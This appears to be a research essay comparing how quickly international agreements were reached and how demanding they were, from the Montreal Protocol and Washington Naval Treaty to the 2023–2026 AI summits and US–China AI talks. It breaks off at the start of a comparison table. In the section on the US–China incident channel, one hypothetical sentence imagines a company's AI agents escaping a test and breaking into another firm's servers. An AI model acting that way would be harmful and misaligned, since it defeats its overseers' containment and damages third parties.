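From 1990, the Montreal Protocol required members to review its limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. The first assessment helped make the case for a phase-out. It confirmed that CFCs caused the severe ozone losses over Antarctica each spring and found that ozone had also declined over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. Tolba told the London meeting that even if all production stopped at once, the Antarctic hole would take 80 years to close.

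Stronger evidence gave governments a reason to strengthen the protocol, and cheaper substitutes made it easier to do so. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. British ministers and others told the London meeting that manufacturers were developing alternatives. The protocol itself probably helped make substitutes cheaper, because companies had more reason to invest in them once they knew the CFC market would shrink.

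The biological weapons case suggests that regular review is not enough to strengthen an agreement. Members have met roughly every five years to review the convention and consider new science, yet these meetings have produced no inspections. Science has also made the problem harder in some respects, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons and has become smaller and cheaper. Even with better evidence of the danger, governments would still need a way to inspect laboratories without exposing their secrets.

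Nuclear testing is a partial counterexample to the idea that technical progress leads to deeper agreements. Seismologists became much better at detecting underground explosions from a distance after 1963, which reduced the need for the inspections that had divided the superpowers. But the two governments still wanted to test, so easier verification did not make a ban more acceptable to them.

Governments strengthened FATF's money laundering controls after the 2001 attacks because they valued the controls more, even though the controls had not become cheap. Banks still complain about the expense. A shock can thus lead governments to deepen an agreement even when costs don't fall, especially when an existing organisation has staff and rules that they can extend quickly. Governments adopted new conventions just as fast after Chernobyl, but then faced no similar pressure to revise them.

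### Starting with the willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, offered another explanation. They observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want, and argued that this can be a deliberate way to protect depth. The most willing countries set a demanding standard first, and others join when they are ready to accept it. If the reluctant countries took part from the beginning, they would weaken the terms.

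Suppose, for example, that seven countries want to cut a pollutant by 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent respectively. They must all make the same cut, and they vote to raise or lower it in small steps. Either all seven start together, or the three keenest start and the rest join one at a time, keenest first. The final cut depends on the voting rule.

| Votes needed to change the cut | All seven start together | Three start, four join later |
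|---|---|---|
| More than half | 40% | 40% |
| Two thirds | 30% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 50% |

With a simple majority, the latecomers eventually outvote the founders, and starting small achieves nothing. With a two-thirds rule, a change needs five votes. If the three most reluctant countries join at the start, they can block a rise above 30 percent, because only four countries want to go higher. If they join later, the same rule prevents them from lowering the founders' 60 percent below 50, because five countries want to come down to 50 but only four want to go lower.

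The example assumes that a country wanting a 10 percent cut would join an agreement that requires a 50 percent cut. It would join only if staying out were worse, perhaps because members restrict trade with outsiders or pay newcomers to join. Starting small therefore works best alongside such penalties or payments, which might also explain the result.

FATF fits this pattern well. It grew from 16 members to 35 by 2010, and the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* lists 40. It also spread its rules through regional bodies, reaching more than 180 jurisdictions in total by 2010. Newcomers had to accept rules that a small group of mostly rich countries had written.

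The Montreal Protocol only partly fits the pattern of a small group whose later members must accept its existing terms. Countries that joined late immediately had to meet the same obligations as existing members, except that developing countries had extra time, so latecomers could not negotiate easier terms. But the first members included most of the large producers, and more than fifty states attended the conference that adopted the protocol. Three states negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but it opened to all states within days, and later members could not tighten it without the original three's consent.

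Gilligan doubted that the founders of major economic institutions had followed the strategy of starting small. The GATT admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries early on, including India, and much of its later growth came from former colonies that could join with little difficulty. The International Monetary Fund opened with 39 members in 1946, and its founders did not try to limit it to countries committed to stable exchange rates. These examples don't refute the theory, which is about what starting small can achieve, but they weaken the claim that it explains how institutions usually grow. Later members can also dilute an agreement. Bearce and colleagues found that the GATT and WTO did less for trade as they expanded.

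### Explanations that arrived together

The table shows how the explanations line up with the six cases.

| | Montreal | FATF | Hotline | Test ban | Biological weapons | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change without ratification | Yes, for listed chemicals | Yes | Yes | No | Only for nonbinding measures | Only for practical measures |
| Penalties for outsiders | Yes | Yes, later | No | No | No | No |
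| Low or falling cost of doing more | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Mixed |
| Regular expert review | Yes | Yes | Technical only | No | Yes, but weak | Limited |
| Small group first, others later | Partly | Yes | Not applicable | No | No | No |

Montreal and FATF had nearly all of these advantages, and the three agreements that changed little had few of them, so it is impossible to say how much each advantage contributed. Nobody knows whether the Montreal Protocol's members would have used its voting rule to adopt a phase-out if there had been no substitutes for CFCs. Even with substitutes, more production might have moved to countries outside the protocol if there had been no trade penalties.

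These cases are better evidence of what isn't necessary or sufficient for strengthening an agreement than of what is. The hotline improved without penalties for outsiders, but it involved only two countries, so there was nobody to penalise. The biological weapons meetings show that regular review can fail to produce stronger terms. Each superpower could veto changes to both the hotline agreement and the test ban, so the contrast between them is the best evidence that a government's willingness to accept the next step matters separately from the amendment rule. But this compares only two agreements, and they concerned very different things.

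The agreements that were strengthened later did not differ consistently from the others in legal force or in the length of the original talks. FATF's nonbinding recommendations became much more demanding, while the binding ban on biological weapons never acquired inspections. The test ban, the accident conventions and the biological weapons convention all changed little, although the test ban was by far the fastest of the six, the accident conventions took less time than the Montreal Protocol, and the biological weapons convention took more.

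All six are also famous agreements that survived. Geddes warned about studying only successes, and this list omits the weak agreements that governments abandoned or forgot. Half of the six grew stronger, but that doesn't show how often shallow agreements do. A fair estimate would need a sample of shallow agreements chosen without knowing what became of them.

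## Have major powers ever agreed quickly to demanding terms?

Major powers have agreed quickly to demanding terms at least once. At the Washington Naval Conference, which ran for twelve weeks from November 1921 to February 1922, the three largest naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, including some that the United States and Japan were still building. Two other cases come close. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, speaking eight days apart, each promised to withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons, but the promises were not negotiated as a joint text. In 2013 the United States and Russia took three days to agree on how to remove Syria's chemical weapons, but the terms applied to Syria, which was not part of the talks.

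### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed deep cuts and a ten-year halt to new battleships, as EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference* recounts. He made the proposal in the opening speech on 12 November and told the delegates how many ships each country should give up.

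| | Ships to scrap in Hughes's proposal | Tonnage to give up | Capital ship limit in the treaty (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 19 | 583,375 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 315,000 | 3 |
| Total | 66 | 1,878,043 | | |

The British tonnage includes four battlecruisers that Britain had ordered but not yet started. France and Italy, the other two parties, got limits of 175,000 tons each. The final list of ships differed slightly from Hughes's. Japan kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States finished two more ships and Britain could build two.

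The proposal was less drastic than the total of 66 ships makes it look, because 44 were older vessels, many of them obsolete. But unfinished and planned ships made up 57 percent of the tonnage. One American battleship, the *Washington*, was about three quarters complete when work stopped, and the navy later sank it in weapons tests.

Some of the other ships might never have entered service anyway. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes growing opposition in Congress to the naval build-up, led by Senator William Borah. In Japan, where the navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921, moderates feared that an arms race would damage the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Governments short of money would probably have delayed or cancelled some ships without a treaty, but they are much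 less likely to have stopped building for ten years while their rivals remained free to continue. The treaty was therefore deep, though less so than the tonnage suggests.

The United States and Japan disagreed most over the ratio of their tonnage. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60 percent in mid-December, about five weeks into the conference. In return, the three main powers agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which left the United States without a major fortified base west of Hawaii. According to the National WWII Museum, the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also recognised that limits would shrink the American fleet. A wider scope made agreement easier in this case, since a treaty about ships alone would not have included the concession on bases.

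American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to. This removed much of the uncertainty that can prolong bargaining.

### The move to cruisers

The negotiators could not agree on how many smaller warships each country should have. France refused tight limits on submarines, and Britain would not limit the ships it used to hunt them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. An encyclopedia entry, *Washington Naval Conference*, overstates this gap by saying that the treaty did not mention cruisers.

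All five countries then began building cruisers at or near the maximum size allowed. Competition had shifted from battleships to cruisers, although the new ships were much less powerful than the battleships they partly replaced. The United States, Britain and Japan tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but failed. They agreed on limits at London in 1930 and also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on cruisers.

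The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Governments could count each other's battleships because the ships took years to build in large shipyards and were nearly impossible to hide. Weight was harder to check, and Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. The excess weight was serious on individual ships, but no country secretly built an extra battleship while the treaty was in force.

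Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and their influence grew in the 1930s. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. It had restrained battleship building for nearly fifteen years, a long time for an agreement reached in three months, but it failed once a major party no longer wanted the limits.

No important naval power was missing, either. The 1919 peace settlement had already restricted the German navy, and Soviet Russia, which the organisers did not invite, had little of its fleet left. So the absence of a key holdout can't explain why this agreement was reached so quickly.

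### The nuclear pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar promises for Soviet forces. A second pair of announcements followed in January 1992, with Boris Yeltsin speaking for Russia. Together, the announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

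Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that each government would act on its own and challenge the other to do the same. The two sides never sat down to agree a text, so this was not strictly a fast negotiation. Each president chose his own terms, which left almost nothing to bargain over.

The results were still large. The United States gave up about 2,150 ground-launched warheads and removed hundreds of other weapons from its ships and naval bases. The Soviet numbers are uncertain because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 to more than 20,000. By May 1992, Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons kept in other republics. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest cut ever in so short a time. That cut includes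 weapons that the United States would have retired without the initiatives.

How much either side gave up is unclear. Germany had reunified in 1990, and many of the American shells and missiles could now hit only friendly territory or countries that were leaving the Soviet bloc. Bush had already cancelled plans to replace these weapons. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt in August, and both governments worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up. So although the pledges cut deeply into what the two armies had deployed, they may have cut much less into what their governments still wanted to keep.

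The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years on START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons and included detailed inspections. They signed it less than two months before the presidents made their 1991 pledges, which had no legal force and no verification. The pledges also left out the American bombs that aircraft could deliver from bases in Europe, although Gorbachev offered to store such weapons if the United States did the same.

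No one outside Russia knows exactly how many of the promised weapons it destroyed. Analysts estimate that it now has between one and two thousand tactical warheads, which implies a very large reduction since 1991. But American officials have accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, and in 2023 it announced that it had moved some tactical weapons to Belarus. The United States plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on submarines. Either president could abandon the pledges without notice, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaty.

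### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired shells filled with sarin, a nerve agent, at a civilian area, killing more than 1,000 people, according to an American official's account in the Stanley Center's *The Right People and the Right Question*. The United States threatened military strikes. John Kerry, the secretary of state, then said Syria could avoid them by giving up its chemical weapons, but predicted that it would refuse. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, offered to try to persuade Syria to agree.

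Kerry and Lavrov announced a framework on 14 September, after three days of negotiations in Geneva (Al-Monitor, 2013). Many commentators expected the plan to fail. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recalls a *Foreign Policy* headline that gave it "almost no chance".

The *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), circulated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, set strict terms. Syria had a week to list its weapons and facilities. It had to destroy its production equipment by November and eliminate the whole programme in the first half of 2014. The framework also gave inspectors the right to visit any site in the country. The UN Security Council unanimously approved the plan on 27 September and made it binding on Syria.

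American and Russian experts had estimated Syria's chemical weapons stockpile at about 1,000 tonnes. Syria declared about 1,300, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014. Other countries then destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

For Syria, this was a deep commitment, since its government had spent decades building the programme and gave it up only under pressure. But Syria did not negotiate the framework. When reporters asked whether it had accepted the terms, an official at the State Department's *Background Briefing in Geneva* (2013) replied, "We weren't negotiating with the Syrians." The United States and Russia negotiated it, and they had little to give up themselves, which made it easier to agree quickly. The United States set aside strikes that Congress might not have supported, and Russia used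 its influence to support a plan that spared its ally from attack.

The government of Bashar al-Assad also kept some of its capability. The OPCW later blamed it for two sarin attacks in March 2017, and al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) infers that it had either hidden some sarin or started making more. It also used chlorine, which had not been part of the declared stockpile. International law bans chlorine as a weapon, but no government can eliminate its entire supply because the chemical has ordinary industrial uses. This was another case of displacement, from sarin to a chemical that was easier to obtain. Quillen's *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2026) counts dozens of chlorine and sarin attacks across the civil war.

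Investigators learned more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been connected to chemical weapons. In May 2026, 19 of 26 long-running questions about Syria's declaration were still open, and inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared munitions. The new government then declared 42 aerial bombs and destroyed them in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November, OPCW inspectors found what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

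Nobody knows what share of the original stockpile the 1,300 tonnes represented. *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* calls the pressure on Assad a partial success, which seems fair because the removal left him with far fewer chemical weapons but didn't end the attacks.

More time in Geneva might not have produced a better result. The Americans thought at least 45 sites were connected to the programme, but they did not go through the locations with the Russians, according to the State Department. A longer negotiation could have produced an agreed list of sites. It would also have given Syria more time to move and hide weapons, which officials thought it was already doing.

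### What made these agreements fast?

The table compares the three fast cases with four other sets of talks that were slower or failed. The comparison is especially useful where the same governments took part in both.

| Talks | Main parties | Proposal prepared in advance | Delay became costly | Objects easy to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in 12 weeks |
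| Geneva, 1927 | 3 | Only rival plans | Less so | Yes | Failed after 6 weeks |
| London, 1930 | 5 | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes | Treaty in 3 months |
| START, 1982–91 | 2 | Only rival plans | Not for most of the talks | Launchers yes, warheads less so | Treaty in 9 years |
| Nuclear pledges, 1991 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Matching pledges in 8 days |
| Expert meetings on Syria, 2012–13 | 2 | In progress | Not yet | Only if declared | No deal in about a year |
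| Syria framework, 2013 | 2 | In part | Yes | Only if declared | Framework in 3 days |

All the fast cases involved few parties, but so did the slow ones. START had only two, and the Geneva conference, which failed, had three. Having few parties may have helped, but it wasn't enough to produce a quick agreement.

Preparation is a better-supported explanation for the speed of these agreements. Hughes worked on the naval proposal with a few advisers in the weeks before the Washington conference and kept it secret until his opening speech. At Geneva, by contrast, Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. Before the London conference, the American president, Herbert Hoover, and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, narrowed this gap in private, and Britain lowered its demand to 50. If those earlier talks are counted, the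 London agreement took longer than the three months of the conference.

Before the Geneva talks on Syria's chemical weapons, the United States and Russia had done technical work but had no diplomatic plan. Their experts had met about five times in the previous year and produced a "universal matrix" that became the basis for the destruction plan. In the Stanley Center's *Reducing the Problem*, a former American official credits several years of planning. The United States had also built portable equipment for neutralising chemical agents earlier in 2013. But the State Department insisted that no one arrived in Geneva with a complete plan, and that the Russian ideas filled two pages. Both accounts can be right, because the earlier work dealt mostly with how to destroy the weapons, not with what would make Syria surrender them.

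Syria also gives the clearest evidence that urgency matters. The United States and Russia had discussed Syria's chemical weapons for a year without a deal, then reached one in three days once American strikes seemed likely. This fits the war of attrition model, in which parties should settle sooner when delay suddenly becomes more harmful to them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that Assad could avoid strikes only by giving up the weapons. But besides changing the risk of strikes, the August attack made the weapons harder for Russia to defend and brought foreign ministers into talks that officials had previously handled.

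Only the Syrian case involved a direct threat of force. At Washington, the closest equivalent was American wealth. The other powers knew that the United States could outbuild them if Congress paid for the ships, though Borah's campaign made it less certain that Congress would. The 1991 pledges show that a government can also act quickly because it fears losing control of its weapons, without anyone threatening it.

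Countries don't seem to need weapons that are easy to count in order to agree quickly, since the two presidents made pledges about warheads that neither could count. Being easy to count mattered more after the agreements were made. Navies could see whether a rival was building a battleship, so the Washington treaty worked without inspectors. Syria faced the strictest inspections of the three cases and still managed to hide weapons, because bombs and chemicals fit in ordinary buildings.

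### Did they leave out the hard parts?

All three agreements left something out, and a defender of the original explanation could argue that they too were fast for that reason. The naval treaty had no limit on the number of cruisers, the nuclear pledges had no verification, and the Syria framework had no automatic punishment for cheating. The framework stated only that the Security Council "should" act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and military force. Russia could veto any such action, and in February 2017 it and China blocked sanctions over chemical attacks.

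Every agreement leaves something out. START took nine years to negotiate, yet it omitted tactical nuclear weapons and did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles. If any omission counts as proof that governments reach agreements quickly by giving up substance, no fast agreement could be evidence against that claim. Testing the claim requires identifying the issue that most divided the governments, then checking whether the quick agreement settled it.

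By this standard, the objection applies well to the nuclear pledges. Verification had taken up much of the START negotiations, but the presidents skipped it. They could move quickly because they left each other free to decide how much to destroy and whether to prove it.

The objection is also fairly strong for Syria. The United States and Russia both said they wanted the weapons gone, but they disagreed about who had used them and what should happen if Assad cheated. They set aside the question of who was responsible and agreed on a response to cheating that Russia could later block. Notte, who studied their cooperation over the stockpile, describes how later disputes over investigating the attacks became part of a wider confrontation between Russia and the West. Postponing these questions did not prevent the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

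The Washington treaty is the strongest counterexample to the idea that agreements are reached quickly because they are shallow or leave out major powers. The delegates dropped the dispute over cruisers and submarines, which might have delayed or prevented a treaty. But they settled the ratio, the main issue between the United States and Japan, and required all three leading navies to give up ships that mattered to them. The treaty had no penalties for violations, but neither did START, so the lack of penalties can't explain why the Washington treaty took twelve weeks and START took nine years.

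The claim that agreements can be reached quickly only if their terms are shallow or major powers are left out is therefore too strong. A weaker claim, that quick agreements tend to postpone at least one serious dispute, fits all three cases, but slow agreements often do the same. These cases were chosen because they were fast and demanding, so they can't show how common such agreements are. The Washington treaty shows that they are possible, although it came from an unusual combination of a detailed American proposal, expensive fleets that governments wanted to stop paying for, and ships that everyone could count.

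## What have quick AI agreements required so far?

Since 2023, governments have reached several AI agreements within months, and the United States and China reached one in under a week by the shortest measure. These agreements have mostly committed governments to hold talks, exchange information and affirm general principles. Nothing published under them requires a frontier developer to change what it does. The United States and China, the two main AI powers, both joined some of these agreements and stayed out of others, but the terms were light whether or not they took part.

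### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. On AI, the visit mainly opened the way for talks. According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on US–China technology relations, described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain. The two governments had held formal AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, without reaching an agreement.

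In early September, Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials were preparing to hold talks on AI safety risks in the middle of the month. According to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), which relayed the story on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, these would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The officials met on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of wider consultations on trade.

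President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes with two items on AI. The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

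The agreement was quick whether measured from the weekend talks (less than a week), the Reuters report (about three weeks), or the Beijing summit (a little over four months).

It was also vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese firm's servers, nothing published establishes whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, or how soon. Even the modest 1963 hotline agreement gave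 each government definite duties.

The same summit produced more precise terms on other subjects. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, records that China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides were working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. The officials therefore had time to write specific commitments, but on AI they either could not agree on any or did not want them.

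On 24 September, before the meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Given that position, another month of talks probably would not have produced limits on AI development. The choice in September seems to have been between a shallow agreement and none, as it may have been for the Moscow Treaty in 2002.

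### Two accounts of one agreement

The governments published separate texts instead of a joint one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The table also includes what each side has said about the purpose of the talks.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
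| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American choice |
| New limits on AI | Trump wanted none and said China agreed | Xi urged safeguards and human control |
| Longer-term aim | Manage risks while keeping the American lead | Discuss rules and standards for the whole world |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry did not go that far, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and official Chinese texts in English kept using "AI". The disagreement over the name is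 harmless in itself, but two governments that describe even the name of their talks differently may also disagree about what counts as an incident, which would matter a great deal in an emergency.

The difference over limits on AI is more important. Trump added that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also", in the post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the White House. Xi also argued that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable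 rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The September outcome is consistent with the United States blocking a deep agreement that China wanted, but also with both governments being reluctant. A government risks little by making a general call for rules when it expects the other side to refuse, and China has not published a proposal for binding limits on its own developers as part of these talks.

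### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could help both governments learn how the other looks for dangerous capabilities. But Bessent did not suggest that either government would have to adopt the other's tests or make its companies pass them.

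Relations over AI worsened in the days before the leaders met. At the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 16 November, a reporter asked about a new AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. On the same day, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

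Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a market news aggregator. Trump did not define the phrase. It could mean a ban on some uses of AI, a testing requirement or just the incident channel from September. It seems unlikely to mean anything demanding, because Trump told foreign leaders the same day that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

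Still, "minimum guardrails" differs from Trump's September position of leaving AI "exactly where it is." If his view can change that much in two months, longer talks might have achieved more than that position suggested, but it is equally possible that only his wording changed.

The most specific result came out a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. He described it in one version as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another as meaning that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover air defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, which both countries have reason to want,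 while the second probably would not.

Even the broader version might change little. Since 2012, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without banning weapons that select their own targets. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is less precise because "major military action", unlike a nuclear launch, has no agreed meaning.

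Compliance would also be very hard to check. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just clicked to approve it. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the race for AI supremacy, in which he said American labs needed to keep their lead.

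### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments scheduled a session of the dialogue for November. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 5 December, there appears to be no public report that the session took place. Officials may have met privately, or either government may count the discussions in Shenzhen as the session. The governments have been more open about trade. The new Board of Trade, which is meant to settle the tariff cuts, first met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week.

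There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working yet. This is less surprising, because the September statements promised to set it up but gave no date. The lack of news is also weak evidence, because the channel is for confidential warnings and governments could be testing or using it without telling anyone. Still, officials have publicly praised the channel, so it would be odd to launch it in secret.

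Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to the Russian news agency report *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (РИА Новости, 2026). The known business is mostly trade, including the tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January, and no AI agreement appears to be planned. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that the United States had thinned out the G20's agenda and saw the summit chiefly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

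George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the APEC meetings, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with it could show results and build trust. If he is right, the leaders chose what to agree on partly by how quickly they could agree on it. Quick agreements would then be shallow even though no one had given up a deeper one.

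### The summit declarations

Other AI agreements have involved many more governments. The first was the Bletchley Declaration, published on 1 November 2023 at a summit that the British government had announced less than five months earlier. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, including the United States and China. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm, and agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies. The declaration assigns developers of those models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but doesn't require any government to enforce it.

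On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with several leading AI companies that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. The two texts fit the usual expectation that smaller groups can agree to stronger commitments, though the testing arrangement was also voluntary. Companies made further voluntary pledges at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

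The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement supporting AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. About 60 countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused, even though the statement would have required almost nothing of them. The American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

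A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that listed voluntary initiatives on access to AI, research and trustworthy systems. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States could still endorse the declaration because it didn't create any.

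Military AI has its own summit series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments considered a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for the use of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States, which had endorsed the two earlier REAIM texts, did not sign, and neither did China. According to Bessent, the two countries' leaders accepted a version of the declaration's central principle nine months later in Shenzhen, but without its more practical provisions on testing and command.

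### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding, unlike the other quick AI agreements. Negotiations ran from 2022 to March 2024, and the convention opened for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. China did not take part in the negotiations.

The convention requires its members to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has harmed, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Each member also reports on its progress to a conference of all the members.

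These duties are much weaker for frontier developers than for public authorities. A government must apply the convention's rules to its own agencies, but it can address the risks from private companies by other means. Press reports during the talks said the United States and several allies wanted to leave companies out altogether, so this option was a compromise. The convention also largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore spend months training and testing a model before most of the rules applied, even though some of the most serious concerns about advanced AI involve models that developers have built but not released.

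The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. Some may have done so since, but the United States looks very unlikely to ratify it under a president who opposes robust regulation.

### Seven agreements compared

Governments rarely announce when they start drafting a summit declaration, so the first table gives the time since the previous summit in the series for the Paris, REAIM and New Delhi texts. This is an upper limit, and drafting probably took much less time.

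| Agreement | Time taken | Legal form | Absent from the US–China pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Under 5 months from the summit's announcement | Political statement | Neither |
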